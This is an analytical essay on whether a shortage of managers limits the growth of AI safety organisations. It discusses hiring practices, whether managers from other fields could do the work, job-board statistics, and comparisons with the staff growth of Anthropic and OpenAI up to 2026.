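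Another reader suggested that many young founders are not ready to hire senior people. A senior manager needs real authority, may disagree with the founder and will change how things are done. A founder who is uncomfortable with this may keep running hiring rounds, repeatedly reject people for "culture fit", or settle for someone junior who won't argue. If that is common, the critics are right that the employer is the obstacle, but the underlying problem is still a lack of management skill, because the founder doesn't know how to manage a manager.

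Whether there is a shortage also depends partly on what employers count as a qualified applicant. The organisers of a programme for newcomers to generalist work spoke to about 30 senior leaders and reported that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants. They said other posts often attract hundreds of applicants, but only zero to five meet the core requirements of strong commitment to the mission, meaningful knowledge of AI safety, and general competence.

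Suppose, to take an invented round, that 400 people apply. A quarter are competent, a fifth of those are strongly committed, and a tenth of those know the field well. Then two people qualify:

400 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 2

Without the requirement for knowledge of the field, 20 of the 400 applicants would qualify. An employer who insisted on that knowledge would report a severe shortage, while one willing to teach it would report a good choice of candidates from the same applicants. The critics' case therefore depends heavily on whether a manager can do the job without that knowledge or learn it quickly.

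### Hobbhahn's case for more organisations

The complaint that AI safety wastes able people is older than the current worry about managers. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn (2023) argued that people should found more organisations because the existing ones rejected too many good candidates and could not grow fast enough to absorb them. He had just founded Apollo Research, which looks for signs that AI systems deceive the people responsible for them, and he warned readers that this made him biased. He thought one could start a handful of new organisations from the applicants to Apollo's first hiring round alone.

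He guessed there were between 2 and 20 times as many suitable people as places. The lower figure includes only people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting, and the higher figure includes those who could do so within six months with decent mentorship. He said he had no solid method and based the guess on his impressions of who was failing to get jobs and training places.

The gap between the two figures consists of people who would need a mentor. If Hobbhahn's guess was anywhere near right, most of the talent wasted in 2023 would have needed a supervisor, which supports much of what defenders of a management limit claim. His numbers also mostly concern researchers and engineers, so they show little about whether the field was turning away managers.

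Hobbhahn accepted that mentorship was "a huge bottleneck" but denied that this was a reason to wait before starting new organisations. Senior people all started as juniors, and he thought many fairly junior people would already make good mentors, some because they had managed people in other fields. Many of the best potential mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had little reason to take on newcomers. New organisations would give more people a chance to learn to supervise, and if one failed, its staff could take their experience elsewhere. He thought little would be lost by trying, because most of these people would otherwise not be working on AI safety.

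A reader who asked several organisations why they did not hire more people reported that growth was harder than it looked. Large organisations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's mistakes damage the reputation of the others. This suggests that management limits the size of existing organisations, but that many small groups might get round the limit. However, each new group needs a capable leader, who might otherwise have managed a team elsewhere.

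Hobbhahn had worried about finding operations staff before he founded Apollo, but stopped worrying afterwards. He wrote that good people were available if employers offered them an attractive job instead of describing operations as whatever nobody else wanted to do. This is hard to reconcile with the 27 searches of 2026. One explanation is that a new organisation needs a capable all-rounder, while the later searches were for senior staff to run something larger. Another is that Apollo was more willing to look outside the AI safety community. *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an announcement for a 2026 panel discussion, introduces Apollo's people and operations manager, Joping Chai, as someone who came from outside that community after working in consulting, online retail and Singapore's civil service. Her case fits the second explanation, though it is only one example.

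Two replies to Hobbhahn show how hard it is to judge the rejected candidates. One reader reasonably asked why organisations advertised such high salaries if they had so many suitable applicants. The salaries suggest that employers thought the people they wanted were scarce. The other reply came from a machine-learning engineer who had led a team, spent a year and a half doing independent safety research, and been rejected by many organisations. The engineer later added that the discussion had led to a good job. Employers had apparently been rejecting someone worth hiring, or at least someone whom one employer thought worth hiring after a personal introduction.

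Since 2023, several incubators have become available to people who want to start an organisation, offering them support and sometimes money. Hobbhahn hoped that at least half of MATS fellows would find jobs straight after the programme and thought the field was far from that. MATS has since reported an 80% placement rate. This rate can include people who found a job a year later, so the two measures are not quite the same, but fellows' prospects have clearly improved. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 10% of MATS fellows founded organisations.

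The field has still grown more slowly than he wanted. He argued that it should grow tenfold every two years, or about thirtyfold in three. By rough headcounts, it grew less than threefold between 2022 and 2025. Fellowships now produce many newcomers, and his complaint may still hold for those from less prestigious programmes. Nobody seems to have repeated even his informal estimate of the gap.

### The cost of a bad hire and the cost of a vacancy

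An employer may be right to leave a post empty rather than hire the wrong person. That depends on how much harm a bad hire would do, how much a good one would achieve, and how much the extra months of searching improve the odds of finding a good one.

Suppose a good manager is worth one unit a month, and an organisation cares about the next 24 months. It could appoint today's best candidate, who has a 70% chance of working out. Or it could search for another six months and find someone with an 80% chance. Let B be the total harm done by a bad manager, measured in months of a good manager's work:

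- appoint now: 0.7 × 24 − 0.3 × B = 16.8 − 0.3B
- keep searching: 0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × B = 14.4 − 0.2B

Searching is better only if B is greater than 24, meaning that a bad manager would have to destroy two years of a good manager's work. That is a lot, but an organisation would lose about that much if two researchers resigned because of a bad manager and each took a year to replace. The calculation slightly favours searching, because it ignores the staff time that searching takes and the chance to replace a bad manager before the two years are up.

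Now suppose the extra search raises the chance of success to 90%. The value of searching becomes 16.2 − 0.1B, so searching is better when B is greater than 3. A difference of ten percentage points changes the answer from "almost never wait" to "usually wait", and no employer in the field is likely to know the chance of success that precisely.

The limited evidence suggests that a long hiring process often adds little. If the best assessments predict performance only moderately well, a sixth interview probably adds less than the first. Some of the delay adds nothing. According to the matchmaker, employers sometimes give candidates about a day to complete a task and then take weeks to reply. An employer would learn much more by working alongside someone for weeks, so a work trial may be worthwhile when another round of essays is not.

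Those who expect powerful AI soon should be even less willing to wait. If an organisation cares only about the next 12 months and searching raises its chance of hiring a good manager from 70% to 80%, waiting makes sense only if a bad manager would set it back by at least 36 months of good work.

Defenders of selective hiring can say that a shortage of supervisors makes bad hires more harmful, because nobody notices or corrects their mistakes. This argument is strong for junior staff, since a junior who needs constant help may for months take more from a small team than they contribute. It is much weaker for managers, because the shortage also makes a good manager more valuable, so each month a post stays vacant does more harm.

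One reader with experience of hiring in financial and professional services said that those industries mostly accept the occasional bad hire and worry more about leaving posts open. The comparison is limited because large firms can absorb mistakes that would cripple a nonprofit of ten people. But a small organisation could limit the harm from a bad hire instead of trying to avoid every one. A reader of Marais's account suggested short contracts for separate pieces of work, such as a communications strategy, a set of recruitment tests or a review of legal templates. If the arrangement fails, the organisation may still have the templates.

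Short contracts would not suit every management post, because a person can't learn or show much about leading a team in three weeks. They also favour candidates who can afford to leave a job. One person in the applicant study noted that multi-day, in-person work trials are hard for people who live far away, need a visa or have other commitments. Many of the experienced managers the field says it lacks presumably face such obstacles.

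### Which hiring practices fit which cause

If employers are selective because supervision is scarce, they should be strictest with people who need the most supervision and fairly relaxed about those who could provide it. They should test whether candidates can work alone, using as little of their leaders' time as possible. If employers are selective because they are insular, they should be about equally wary of outsiders at every level, and ask candidates about the events they have attended and what they have read as much as about their past work.

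Some hiring practices fit the supervision account. BlueDot reported that employers want people who can work independently, as we would expect if those employers were overstretched. In the employer study, work tests were the main way of choosing operations staff, whatever respondents thought about values, and a test of practical skill doesn't require a candidate to know anyone.

The way organisations hire experienced managers fits badly with the claim that leaders' attention is their scarcest resource. An eight-stage hiring process for someone who will manage a small team takes up a great deal of that attention. Employers also learn little about how much supervision a manager will need from questions that reward familiarity with the community.

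Employers' preference for people they have already worked with may exclude outsiders even if nobody intends it. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that the field designed its fellowships for people early in their careers and that these programs fail people in mid-career. A 45-year-old head of operations is unlikely to spend three months as a junior researcher so that someone can vouch for her. She therefore applies as a stranger, and the employer, who has only her CV, hires a former fellow.

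An employer who rejects good people only because it lacks room should be happy to recommend them to others. According to the matchmaker, many strong runners-up get no such help and have to start over with the next employer. That looks more like neglect than insularity, since passing on a name takes time and needs the candidate's consent. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes attempts to fix this at a 2026 training programme in Berkeley, including a directory of candidates shared between organisations and a three-day workshop for experienced professionals. If several employers used such a directory and still left the same posts empty, the critics' explanation would be harder to defend.

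Part of the problem may be that few people in the field know how to hire managers. Professionals in the applicant study met early-career interviewers, some of whom relied heavily on questions written by AI. Others found several different jobs combined in one advertisement, apparently because the organisation had listed all the work nobody was doing. Running a good hiring round is a management skill, so a field short of managers will tend to hire them badly. Selective hiring would then be partly a result of the shortage and partly a reason it lasts, even without any prejudice.

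Employers' decisions after appointing a manager would distinguish the two accounts better than their hiring rounds do. If a lack of supervision was the obstacle, they should start accepting juniors they would have turned away a year earlier, much as MIRI resumed hiring when one researcher joined, whereas if habit was the obstacle, they will keep rejecting them. Neither interview study reports asking about this.

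## Whether managers from other fields could do the job

If a manager didn't need to know about AI safety, or could learn about it on the job, the field could recruit almost any experienced manager who shared its aims and accepted its pay.

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues most fully that organisations could hire experienced managers from other fields, in response to the claim that a lack of senior managers is holding AI safety back. According to the post, good senior managers have little free time, so they probably haven't read the field's books or taken six weeks off for a course. They rarely apply for jobs that attract 200 applicants, because headhunters and former colleagues bring them offers, but they will sit tests and long interviews once they have a serious chance. Headhunters often place them in industries they know little about, so they are used to learning on the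 job.

The post recommends looking for people with a record of managing well, checking at interview that they share the organisation's ethics and care about its work, and letting them learn the subject afterwards. It concedes that this is unfair to people who have prepared for years and applied for hundreds of jobs, but argues that an employer desperate for managers should do it anyway.

The post gives no example of a manager from another field who succeeded in AI safety. Its evidence is the author's experience of working with great managers, who succeed at nearly everything they try. Such people may well exist, but an employer can't be sure from an interview that a stranger is one of them. The author also guesses that many would accept a nominal salary late in their careers, but nobody seems to have tested this.

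### Growing in stages

An older proposal explains what an organisation might do with these managers once it had them. In September 2023 Denis, who was trying to move into AI safety himself, posted a plan under *There should be more AI safety orgs*. He borrowed it from the way companies expand quickly. Suppose an organisation of 100 people wants to reach 200 within a year:

1. It identifies its most important current work and keeps the right people on it.
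2. It picks about 20 staff, most of them fairly senior, who are good at recruiting, coaching and managing, and makes growth their full-time job for the next few years.
3. It decides what the larger organisation should look like and recruits for that, instead of taking on 100 new graduates.
4. It first hires 10 to 20 relatively senior people and gives each an experienced mentor.
5. After three to six months, these people start mentoring later recruits.
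6. It keeps the new part somewhat separate until it is confident that the two will work well together, but shares its contacts and reputation from the start.

With the same proportions, the nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 staff to 80 would assign eight people to growth and hire perhaps six senior managers first. The other 34 recruits would come to five or six per new manager, at the low end of what a MATS author thought one manager could handle. If the eight spent two years on this, the organisation would lose 16 person-years of their other work. Once fully productive, the 40 extra staff would make up for that in about five months.

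Denis called the scheme vastly oversimplified, and it suits only some of the field. A group of ten would have to release two people, who may be its founders. The plan also uses a lot of management capacity before it creates any, because somebody has to mentor the first senior recruits. Organisations with overstretched leaders have the most to gain but might be unable to start.

In the same discussion, Ben West suggested that most people who could found an organisation would have more impact as managers in an existing one. Hobbhahn replied that existing organisations were hiring too slowly to give a new manager much of a team. An organisation that followed Denis's plan would remove that obstacle, so the plan is a serious alternative to founding more small groups.

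### What employers mean by context

Employers call this missing knowledge "context". After speaking to dozens of experienced professionals who were struggling to enter AI safety, gergo (2025) tried to spell out what it includes in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*. The list covers what the organisations do and how they expect to reduce risk, the main threats from AI, the history of the movement, its well-known thinkers and opponents, and a large vocabulary. It also includes having read certain books, volunteered, and taken part in the field's online forums.

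Some of this knowledge would change a manager's decisions, while some would mainly show that the manager belongs. A head of operations who doesn't know how the organisation hopes to reduce risk may put money in the wrong place, but not having read a particular book on forecasting probably wouldn't lead to that mistake. David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, wrote in reply that he didn't need candidates to know phrases like "takeoff speed", but he did need them to take AI risk seriously, to have thought about it, and to expect powerful AI fairly soon.

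A reader of Marais's account similarly distinguished context, the knowledge a particular role requires, from alignment, which means believing in the work enough not to leave for a better-paid job. The reader had plenty of context in their own job, outside AI, but thought the product was mediocre and would leave for something better. The forum post about senior managers proposes relaxing the requirement for context but keeping the one for alignment, so evidence that employers need committed people doesn't count against the proposal.

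80,000 Hours gives three reasons why employers want both in senior operations and strategy staff.

The first is judgement. Managers in a growing organisation set priorities and sometimes stand in for its leaders, and people who think humanity could go extinct within ten years will allocate resources unusually. For example, a finance director who builds up a large reserve for the 2040s would be prudent at most charities but might be wasting money at one that expects the decisive events before 2030.

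In an older forum argument, a manager with about nine years' experience debated this reason with someone hiring for senior operations posts at a research organisation. The employer gave three real decisions as examples: whether to hire junior or senior researchers, whom the research was for, and whether to encourage weekend work. The employer wrote that people without the context often had strong opinions on such questions that made little sense. The manager replied that these were ordinary problems, and that someone who had seen several workplaces would understand the effects of weekend work better than someone who had seen one. Another reader pointed out that the decision about weekend work requires knowing both what the organisation is trying to achieve and what long hours do to a team, and that two people could have this knowledge between them.

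This seems right, and it weakens the argument from judgement considerably, because an outside manager who works closely with an informed director doesn't need to be an expert on AI risk. But the arrangement uses some of the director's time, which the organisation was trying to save. It works well if the manager asks for guidance on one decision in twenty, and badly if they ask on one in three.

The second reason is culture. 80,000 Hours compares joining an AI safety organisation to joining a climate nonprofit or a political party, where people work better and are happier if they believe in the mission. This is a good reason to require candidates to believe in the mission, but it doesn't show that they must already know the field.

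Employers may also cite culture to avoid people who would disagree with them, and young founders may settle for someone junior for the same reason. gergo expected employers to assume that an older candidate would be harder to persuade about which risks matter most. That is a poor reason to reject an individual, as gergo more or less acknowledged. One reader had often met bias against older people in effective altruism. Another, who had just turned 50 and worked for Successif, an organisation that helps mid-career professionals move into AI risk, had found people receptive but had needed to learn the subject and how the community communicates.

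The third reason is that teaching context takes time, which busy staff are reluctant to give. How much this matters depends on whether a capable newcomer needs weeks or years to learn the context.

### Weeks or years

Several people in the employer study thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough context for most non-research roles in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no experience of AI safety to work with outside institutions. This person learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. The case is encouraging, but the employer chose the example and described the result. Work with outside institutions is also probably where an outsider's experience helps most and their lack of AI safety knowledge does the least harm.

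One commenter was "pretty skeptical" that weeks would be enough without teaching materials that don't exist yet or a lot of individual mentoring, which the commenter doubted anyone provided. The commenter suspected that people who claim otherwise have low standards. Worldviews in the field differ widely, and it is easy to reduce them to a few bullet points and wrongly believe you understand them, as the commenter had done. The commenter also admitted to having little management experience, having run a regional group with one part-time colleague, a part-time contractor and an intern.

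Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy and was speaking for himself, agreed that senior roles can take much longer. He said that someone from quantitative finance or venture capital who wants to assess grants, for example, would need to know the main concepts, the strengths and weaknesses of different plans for reducing risk, and which funders support what. Grantmaking is an unusually demanding example, though, because judging other people's plans is the whole job.

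The two sides may be talking about different jobs, but neither has measured how long anyone took to learn the field. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a vacancy takes up ten hours of a director's week, and finding a manager who already knows the field would take 16 weeks longer than finding one who doesn't. Waiting would then take 160 hours of the director's time. Teaching the outsider for five hours a week would take 60 hours if it lasted 12 weeks and 260 if it lasted a year. Assuming the two candidates are otherwise equally good, the director should hire the outsider if the optimists are right and keep looking if the sceptics are.

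Organisations can also shorten the training. 80,000 Hours reports that some run reading groups, send new staff to conferences or arrange mentoring within the organisation. Newcomers also have to learn things unrelated to AI. One person in the employer study had joined a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to trace them through former staff. Even a manager who knew a lot about AI risk would have had this problem, which written records would have prevented.

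80,000 Hours defends the requirement, but it tells experienced readers to apply before they feel like experts and learn as they go. It also suggests that they need a way to learn about the field and meet people in "a few hours, rather than a few weeks". That is reasonable advice for getting an interview, but it suggests that some of what early hiring stages test can be learned very quickly.

### How much each job requires

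A critic of the employer study objected to calling every non-technical job "generalist", because each is its own specialism. The jobs also differ in how much knowledge of AI safety they require.

Finance and human resources require the least knowledge of the field. According to 80,000 Hours, employers lower the bar for well-defined jobs such as building HR or IT systems, and almost always leave payroll and taxes to other staff or outside consultants. Outsiders may lack knowledge of charities more than of AI. In the employer study, the respondent with the most direct experience of hiring thought a nonprofit background was the best sign for operations roles, because nonprofits have their own legal duties and funding cycles. One of the study's two authors had run operations and finance for small businesses in former Soviet countries, and found that this experience did not transfer directly to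 nonprofits in Europe and the United States. The objection is right here, but finance specialists would fill few posts. Only 43 of the 3,654 advertisements in the analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board asked for finance skills, and 27 of those also asked for operations skills.

Recruiting is harder for outsiders. 80,000 Hours thinks a lead recruiter must know the organisation's work particularly well to notice when an otherwise promising candidate would be a bad fit or would suit a different organisation. A forum commenter called sceats complained that staff who know the field but not recruiting run many hiring rounds because someone has to. Both can be right. An experienced recruiter from elsewhere could write the job description, design the tests and keep candidates informed, while a colleague judged candidates' understanding of AI risk. An organisation that wants one person to do both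 jobs will find few candidates.

Research managers are the most interesting case, because their job was designed to relieve scarcer people of some of their work. They need some familiarity with the research, but employers disagree about how much. In the employer study, one respondent thought even a strong project manager would struggle without a background close to research, while another thought the knowledge could be learned in weeks and seniority mattered more. Organisations have had little chance to find out who is right, because they often recruit research managers from former fellows.

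Suppose a research lead has ten hours a week for supervision and each researcher needs two, so the lead can supervise five people. If half of that time goes on planning, motivation and progress checks, a research manager can take over those tasks without choosing any research questions, and the lead can supervise ten. But this works only if the manager can tell whether a project is late because the researcher is disorganised or because the experiment can't work. Otherwise the manager will either bring every delay to the lead or push someone to finish a hopeless project.

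Research managers therefore make a shortage of research leads less severe but can't end it. The lead still decides what is worth studying, and general management experience is no substitute for the ability to do that. A commenter on the growth of new research fields argued that research has only been taught successfully through something like apprenticeship, and that organising this better would probably no more than double a field's growth rate. The commenter preferred the shortcut of attracting existing researchers, though it can be surprisingly hard to change what researchers work on. Some of them may need little context, which gergo thought mattered less in experimental technical work, such as interpretability, than in theoretical research or broad strategy. An established machine-learning professor might become a good research lead quite quickly, even though an excellent factory manager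 would not.

The disagreement is sharpest over chief operating officers, chiefs of staff and heads of operations, the posts that the surveys found hardest to fill. gergo says context matters less in operations roles and more in middle and upper management, but a head of operations does both. 80,000 Hours describes a chief operating officer as someone who makes strategic decisions with the other leaders and then builds the systems to carry them out, and a chief of staff as someone who learns to handle a problem as the boss would.

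The experienced manager in the weekend-work argument had read senior job descriptions that didn't match this picture. Over half the work was setting up processes, and some jobs seemed to consist of whatever the leaders disliked doing. Yet these employers were wary of candidates who had not worked in effective altruism before. An outsider can do a job that is mostly processes, so an employer who wants that background is asking for too much context. If the job is mostly strategy, asking for context is reasonable, but the advertisement will put off people who could do it. The employer on the other side of the argument had never seen a case this blatant, and said that some candidates were unreasonably opposed to routine work.

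Hiring insiders for these posts has drawbacks too. In one organisation in the employer study, people without an operations background ran operations and made decisions as researchers would, and the organisation had to correct their work and train them further. Few insiders have seen an organisation grow from 30 staff to 100, which is the experience 80,000 Hours would most like candidates to have. Employers who promote a junior colleague with excellent context are betting that management is easier to learn on the job than AI safety. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn wrote that excellent management is hard but achievable, and that books and practice help a lot if an organisation makes management a priority, though he stressed how limited his own experience was.

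### What leadership advertisements ask for

The job-board analysis used 80,000 Hours' labels for the main skills required in jobs advertised between March 2023 and March 2026. It counted a post as leadership if the title contained a word such as "Chief", "Head", "Director" or "Founder", but excluded assistants. This gave 349 posts at 142 organisations, including companies and public bodies.

| Skill | Share of leadership posts |
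|---|---|
| Management | 52.4% |
| Operations | 35.5% |
| Policy | 33.8% |
| Strategy | 27.2% |
| Research | 8.6% |
| Software engineering | 2.9% |

Posts can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The management label appeared with operations in 20.9% of leadership posts, with strategy in 16% and with policy in 15.5%. The author concluded that turning researchers into leaders was probably the wrong way to fill these posts.

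That conclusion is too strong because the count depends on job titles, and employers who want managers with research skills seldom call them directors. Across the whole board, 148 posts combined research with management, almost as many as the 153 that combined operations with management. Only about 30 leadership posts asked for research skills, so at least 118 of the 148 had other titles. Many were presumably for research managers or the leads of small teams. At the UK's AI Security Institute, 24 of 215 posts combined research and management.

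The labels also can't settle whether outsiders are suitable, because none of them covers knowledge of AI safety. An advertisement labelled "management" and "operations" might be open to someone from a hospital or might require years in AI safety. The labels record only the most important skills, and before mid-2024 the board counted strategy as operations. Most senior appointments may not be on the board. Barnes, replying to gergo, estimated that more than 80% of senior hires happen without a public advertisement, compared with about 20% of junior ones. The advertisements may therefore over-represent employers willing to consider strangers.

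The case for outside managers would be much stronger with evidence from other fields on whether managers do better when they know the subject, and neither the forum post nor 80,000 Hours cites any. The critic of the employer study similarly complained that it surveyed only people in AI safety about how to solve the problem, and didn't ask people in more mature fields how, or whether, they had solved it. The authors agreed to look into this.

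In 2018, 80,000 Hours published an article about a shortage of operations staff in effective altruism. It later added a note that the article was somewhat out of date, because more people in the movement had become interested in operations and the jobs now seemed easier to fill with people who were not already active in it. Outsiders apparently helped to ease a shortage that employers had thought serious. But an anonymous writer in policy later quoted that note and reported, after talking to senior people at three or more organisations, that a lack of operations skills was again holding back valuable projects.

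## What the growth of AI companies and wartime projects shows

Anthropic grew from 940 staff at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, took these figures from the prospectus the company issued before going public in November 2026. Critics of the management-bottleneck claim ask why AI safety, a field of one or two thousand people, should already have run out of managers when a single company grew past that size without stopping.

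80,000 Hours cites the same growth as a reason to worry about a shortage of managers, because it thinks safety organisations will have to grow at a similar pace to keep up with the companies.

The companies' growth shows that AI work has no fixed size beyond which it becomes unmanageable. But a field could be far below any limit on its size and still be short of managers this year. To refute the claim that AI safety is short of managers, critics would need to show that the companies found managers in a way that safety organisations could copy, and that the work the companies expanded is similar to safety work.

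### How fast the companies grew

Most of the public headcounts come from journalists. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* collected the figures for 2023. Palazzolo and Muppidi's *OpenAI* gave a figure for January 2026 in an organisation chart for the technology news site The Information, and Palazzolo's *OpenAI* updated it in July. The May figure for Anthropic comes from a similar chart in Palazzolo's *Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) took the March figure for OpenAI from the *Financial Times*, which relied on two unnamed people.

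| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| End of 2024 | | 940 |
| January 2026 | about 4,000 | |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | |
| May 2026 | | about 3,000 |
| July 2026 | about 4,500 | |
| September 2026 | | about 5,300 |

80,000 Hours says, without giving a source, that both companies have grown "roughly 5–10x" since 2023. This fits the figures from the end of 2023 to the middle of 2026, when OpenAI grew about sixfold and Anthropic tenfold. By September, Anthropic had grown almost eighteenfold. Measured from the beginning of 2023, it had grown more than sixtyfold, though that partly reflects how small it was then.

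The May figure for Anthropic is probably too low. If it were right, the company would have added 2,300 people in the next four months, more than in the previous sixteen. The July figure for OpenAI may also be out of date. In March the company reportedly planned to reach about 8,000 staff in 2026, and if it still had 4,500 in July it would have needed to hire 3,500 people in less than six months. The plan shows what OpenAI's leaders thought they could manage, which is weaker evidence than actual headcount.

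### How many leads a growing field needs

An invented field shows what growth at different speeds would demand of its staff. Suppose it has 1,000 people and one lead for every six others, which makes about 143 leads and 857 other staff. If it grows by 24% in a year and keeps the same proportions, it will need 177 leads, or 34 more. If it doubles, it will need 143 more. When all the new leads come from inside the field, the share of other staff it must promote is the growth rate divided by the number of staff per lead:

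- growing by 24%: 24% ÷ 6 = 4%
- doubling: 100% ÷ 6 ≈ 17%

Promoting 4% of staff a year doesn't sound difficult. At the 21% annual growth that McAleese estimated for technical staff, the share would be only 3.5%, or about one person in 29. If AI safety has struggled to find leads while growing at that speed, a shortage of people who could learn to lead is probably not the reason. It seems more likely to be that many researchers would rather not manage, and that most groups have ten people or fewer, so someone ready to lead may have to change employer to get a team.

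A field that doubles every year would have to promote far more than 17% of its non-leads, because half of its 1,000 people would have arrived in the past year. If none of these newcomers is ready to supervise, all 143 existing leads are among the other 500. To get 143 new leads, the field would have to promote 40% of the remaining 357. The same adjustment to 24% growth raises the share only from 4% to about 5%.

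So whether management limits the field depends heavily on how fast people want it to grow. A shortage of leads is unlikely if the field keeps growing at its recent pace, but promotion couldn't supply enough of them for long if it doubled every year.

Anthropic could not have relied on promoting existing staff either. Its real proportions aren't public, but if they matched the invented field's, it would have had about 134 leads at the end of 2024 and needed 757 by September 2026. To fill the gap that way, it would have had to promote 77% of everyone who wasn't already a lead. It must have hired many leads from elsewhere, given its leads much larger teams, or promoted people soon after they joined, and it may well have done all three.

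The critics' case is strongest here, because a determined organisation can grow faster than its own staff learn to manage if it hires people who learned elsewhere. According to Weinberg, Anthropic at first gave priority to engineers and scientists who believed in its aims, but as it has grown it has sought out employees with more ordinary technology backgrounds and business ambitions.

Anthropic seems to have kept some screening for shared values as it grew. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told investors that the company had been "very disciplined" about turning down technically talented people who did not fit its culture. He was selling shares at the time, and nobody outside the company can check how often this happened. But if he is roughly right, an organisation can insist on shared values and still grow more than fivefold in 21 months. That counts against the idea that safety groups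 must choose between mission alignment and fast growth, and somewhat supports those who would relax the requirement for context while keeping the one for alignment.

### What the companies had that nonprofits lack

Defenders of a management limit reply that the companies had advantages no safety organisation has. They could point first to revenue. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were 86 times those of the last quarter of 2024, according to the company's filing (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). Its revenue over twelve months came to more than $6.6 million per employee (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Sales pay for the next round of hiring, and managers can use them to judge fairly quickly whether a new team was worth having. Managers of a team studying whether future AI systems might deceive people get no such signal.

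But investors, not revenue, paid for Anthropic's early growth. In 2023 it more than tripled its staff while selling only about $41 million of products. It had raised more than $7 billion by then, according to Pasricha. AI safety could be in a somewhat similar position if philanthropists really do spend tens of billions of dollars on it. Its funders would also want growth before there were results, though AI safety wouldn't later have customers whose purchases would show whether the funders were right.

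By 2026 money was plainly not limiting Anthropic's hiring. It had raised $141 billion and still held about $132 billion of that at the end of June. But the unspent money doesn't show that Anthropic was short of managers. The company had promised to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it may have had as many staff as it wanted.

The second advantage is pay. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts personnel costs at $1.711 billion for one quarter, or about $322,000 per employee. Nearly two-thirds of this was stock. The rest, which includes bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, comes to roughly $460,000 a year per person. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* describes a 2024 Anthropic advertisement for an administrative business partner, which offered stock plus a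 salary of $140,000 to $190,000. That salary is about what Kairos offers its senior recruits.

Stock matters most for the senior managers whom safety organisations say they can't find. Anthropic granted its chief financial officer 14 million options in 2024, which Reuters valued at roughly $1 billion after the share sale, before taxes and the cost of exercising them. No nonprofit can offer anything like that. But nobody who joined in 2024 could have known what the stock would be worth, so these sums overstate what the company had to promise to recruit people.

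If high pay is the explanation, though, the management-bottleneck claim is weaker, because safety organisations would then be short of managers partly for lack of money. More money would ease the shortage only to the extent that it brought in managers from outside the field, such as a head of operations from a hospital or a software company, since outbidding another safety group for a research lead adds no one to the field.

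The share sale might even send some leads the other way. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 5,100 Anthropic employees held stock worth more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, put the number at about 2,800, including former employees but counting only vested stock. Some of these people have spent years managing fast-growing teams and no longer need a salary. Weinberg reports that many early employees are increasingly alarmed about what advanced AI could do, and that some signed a petition in July 2026 asking the US government to lead an effort to pace its development. A few dozen of them would make a noticeable difference to a field of this size, although those who are worried about AI may decide they can do more by staying.

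The third advantage is the work itself. Engineers at an AI company share code and computing infrastructure, and a manager can often give a new recruit a task with a clear end. AI tools have made this work even easier to expand. Anthropic stated that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code in September 2026, and that each engineer's average daily volume of code was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Volume is a poor measure of useful work, and the company made these claims in a document meant for investors, but they still complicate the original objection. Much of the companies' recent growth in output evidently did not come from hiring thousands of engineers, so headcount alone is a poor guide to what a well-organised group can do.

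Rapid growth also strained management, at least at OpenAI. Politis' *Αναταράξεις στην OpenAI ενόψει της ιστορικής εισόδου στο χρηματιστήριο*, a Greek-language summary of *Financial Times* reporting, describes repeated changes to the company's leadership during 2026. Its long-serving chief operating officer left, as did a chief revenue officer who had joined only the previous December. Employees described fatigue and frustration with the constant reorganisations, while OpenAI called the changes part of its rapid development.

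Some of that turnover came from preparing to sell shares, so growth doesn't explain all of it. But the turnover shows that a large headcount doesn't prove a company is well managed. A company with hundreds of millions of users can survive losing its chief operating officer, but a nonprofit of 40 people might not.

### Whether the safety teams grew too

All these figures cover whole companies, but the comparison with AI safety requires counts of safety researchers, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to publish regularly. The limited evidence suggests that most of the growth happened outside safety research. OpenAI planned to hire largely for product development, engineering, research and sales, and Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it planned to hire more sales staff. Kidd's 2023 remark about Anthropic's small safety teams fits this.

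If safety researchers made up a tenth of Anthropic's staff both at the end of 2023 and in September 2026, their number grew from 30 to 530, nearly as many as McAleese counted in the whole technical safety field in 2025. That would be strong evidence that safety research can expand as fast as other work. If their number grew only from 30 to 60, the company's growth would be almost no evidence of how many safety researchers a lead can take on. The public figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

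Reorganisations make counting harder still. In late July 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had assessed severe risks from advanced models and developed measures against them. According to Politis, the company divided the team's duties among existing teams and managers, with different people responsible for biosecurity and cybersecurity. A count of safety team members would fall even if every member went on doing the same work.

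Anthropic grew from about 300 to 940 staff in 2024. That year its interpretability team expected to be short of managers, even though it shared the company's brand, pay and recruiters. This was a forecast, and the team may have found its managers soon afterwards. Even so, the case undermines any argument that infers what a company's researchers could do simply from the company's growth.

An outsider looking only at headcounts also can't tell a team that lacks managers from one that lacks permission to hire.

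Unlike small nonprofits, companies can also move people they already employ. If a company reassigned a hundred product engineers to security, it could move their managers with them and have a working group within weeks. This might protect the company's models from theft, which matters a great deal for safety. But it wouldn't produce anyone able to choose a direction for alignment research, so it would only show how quickly a company can staff work that product engineers already know how to do.

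### The Manhattan Project as a model

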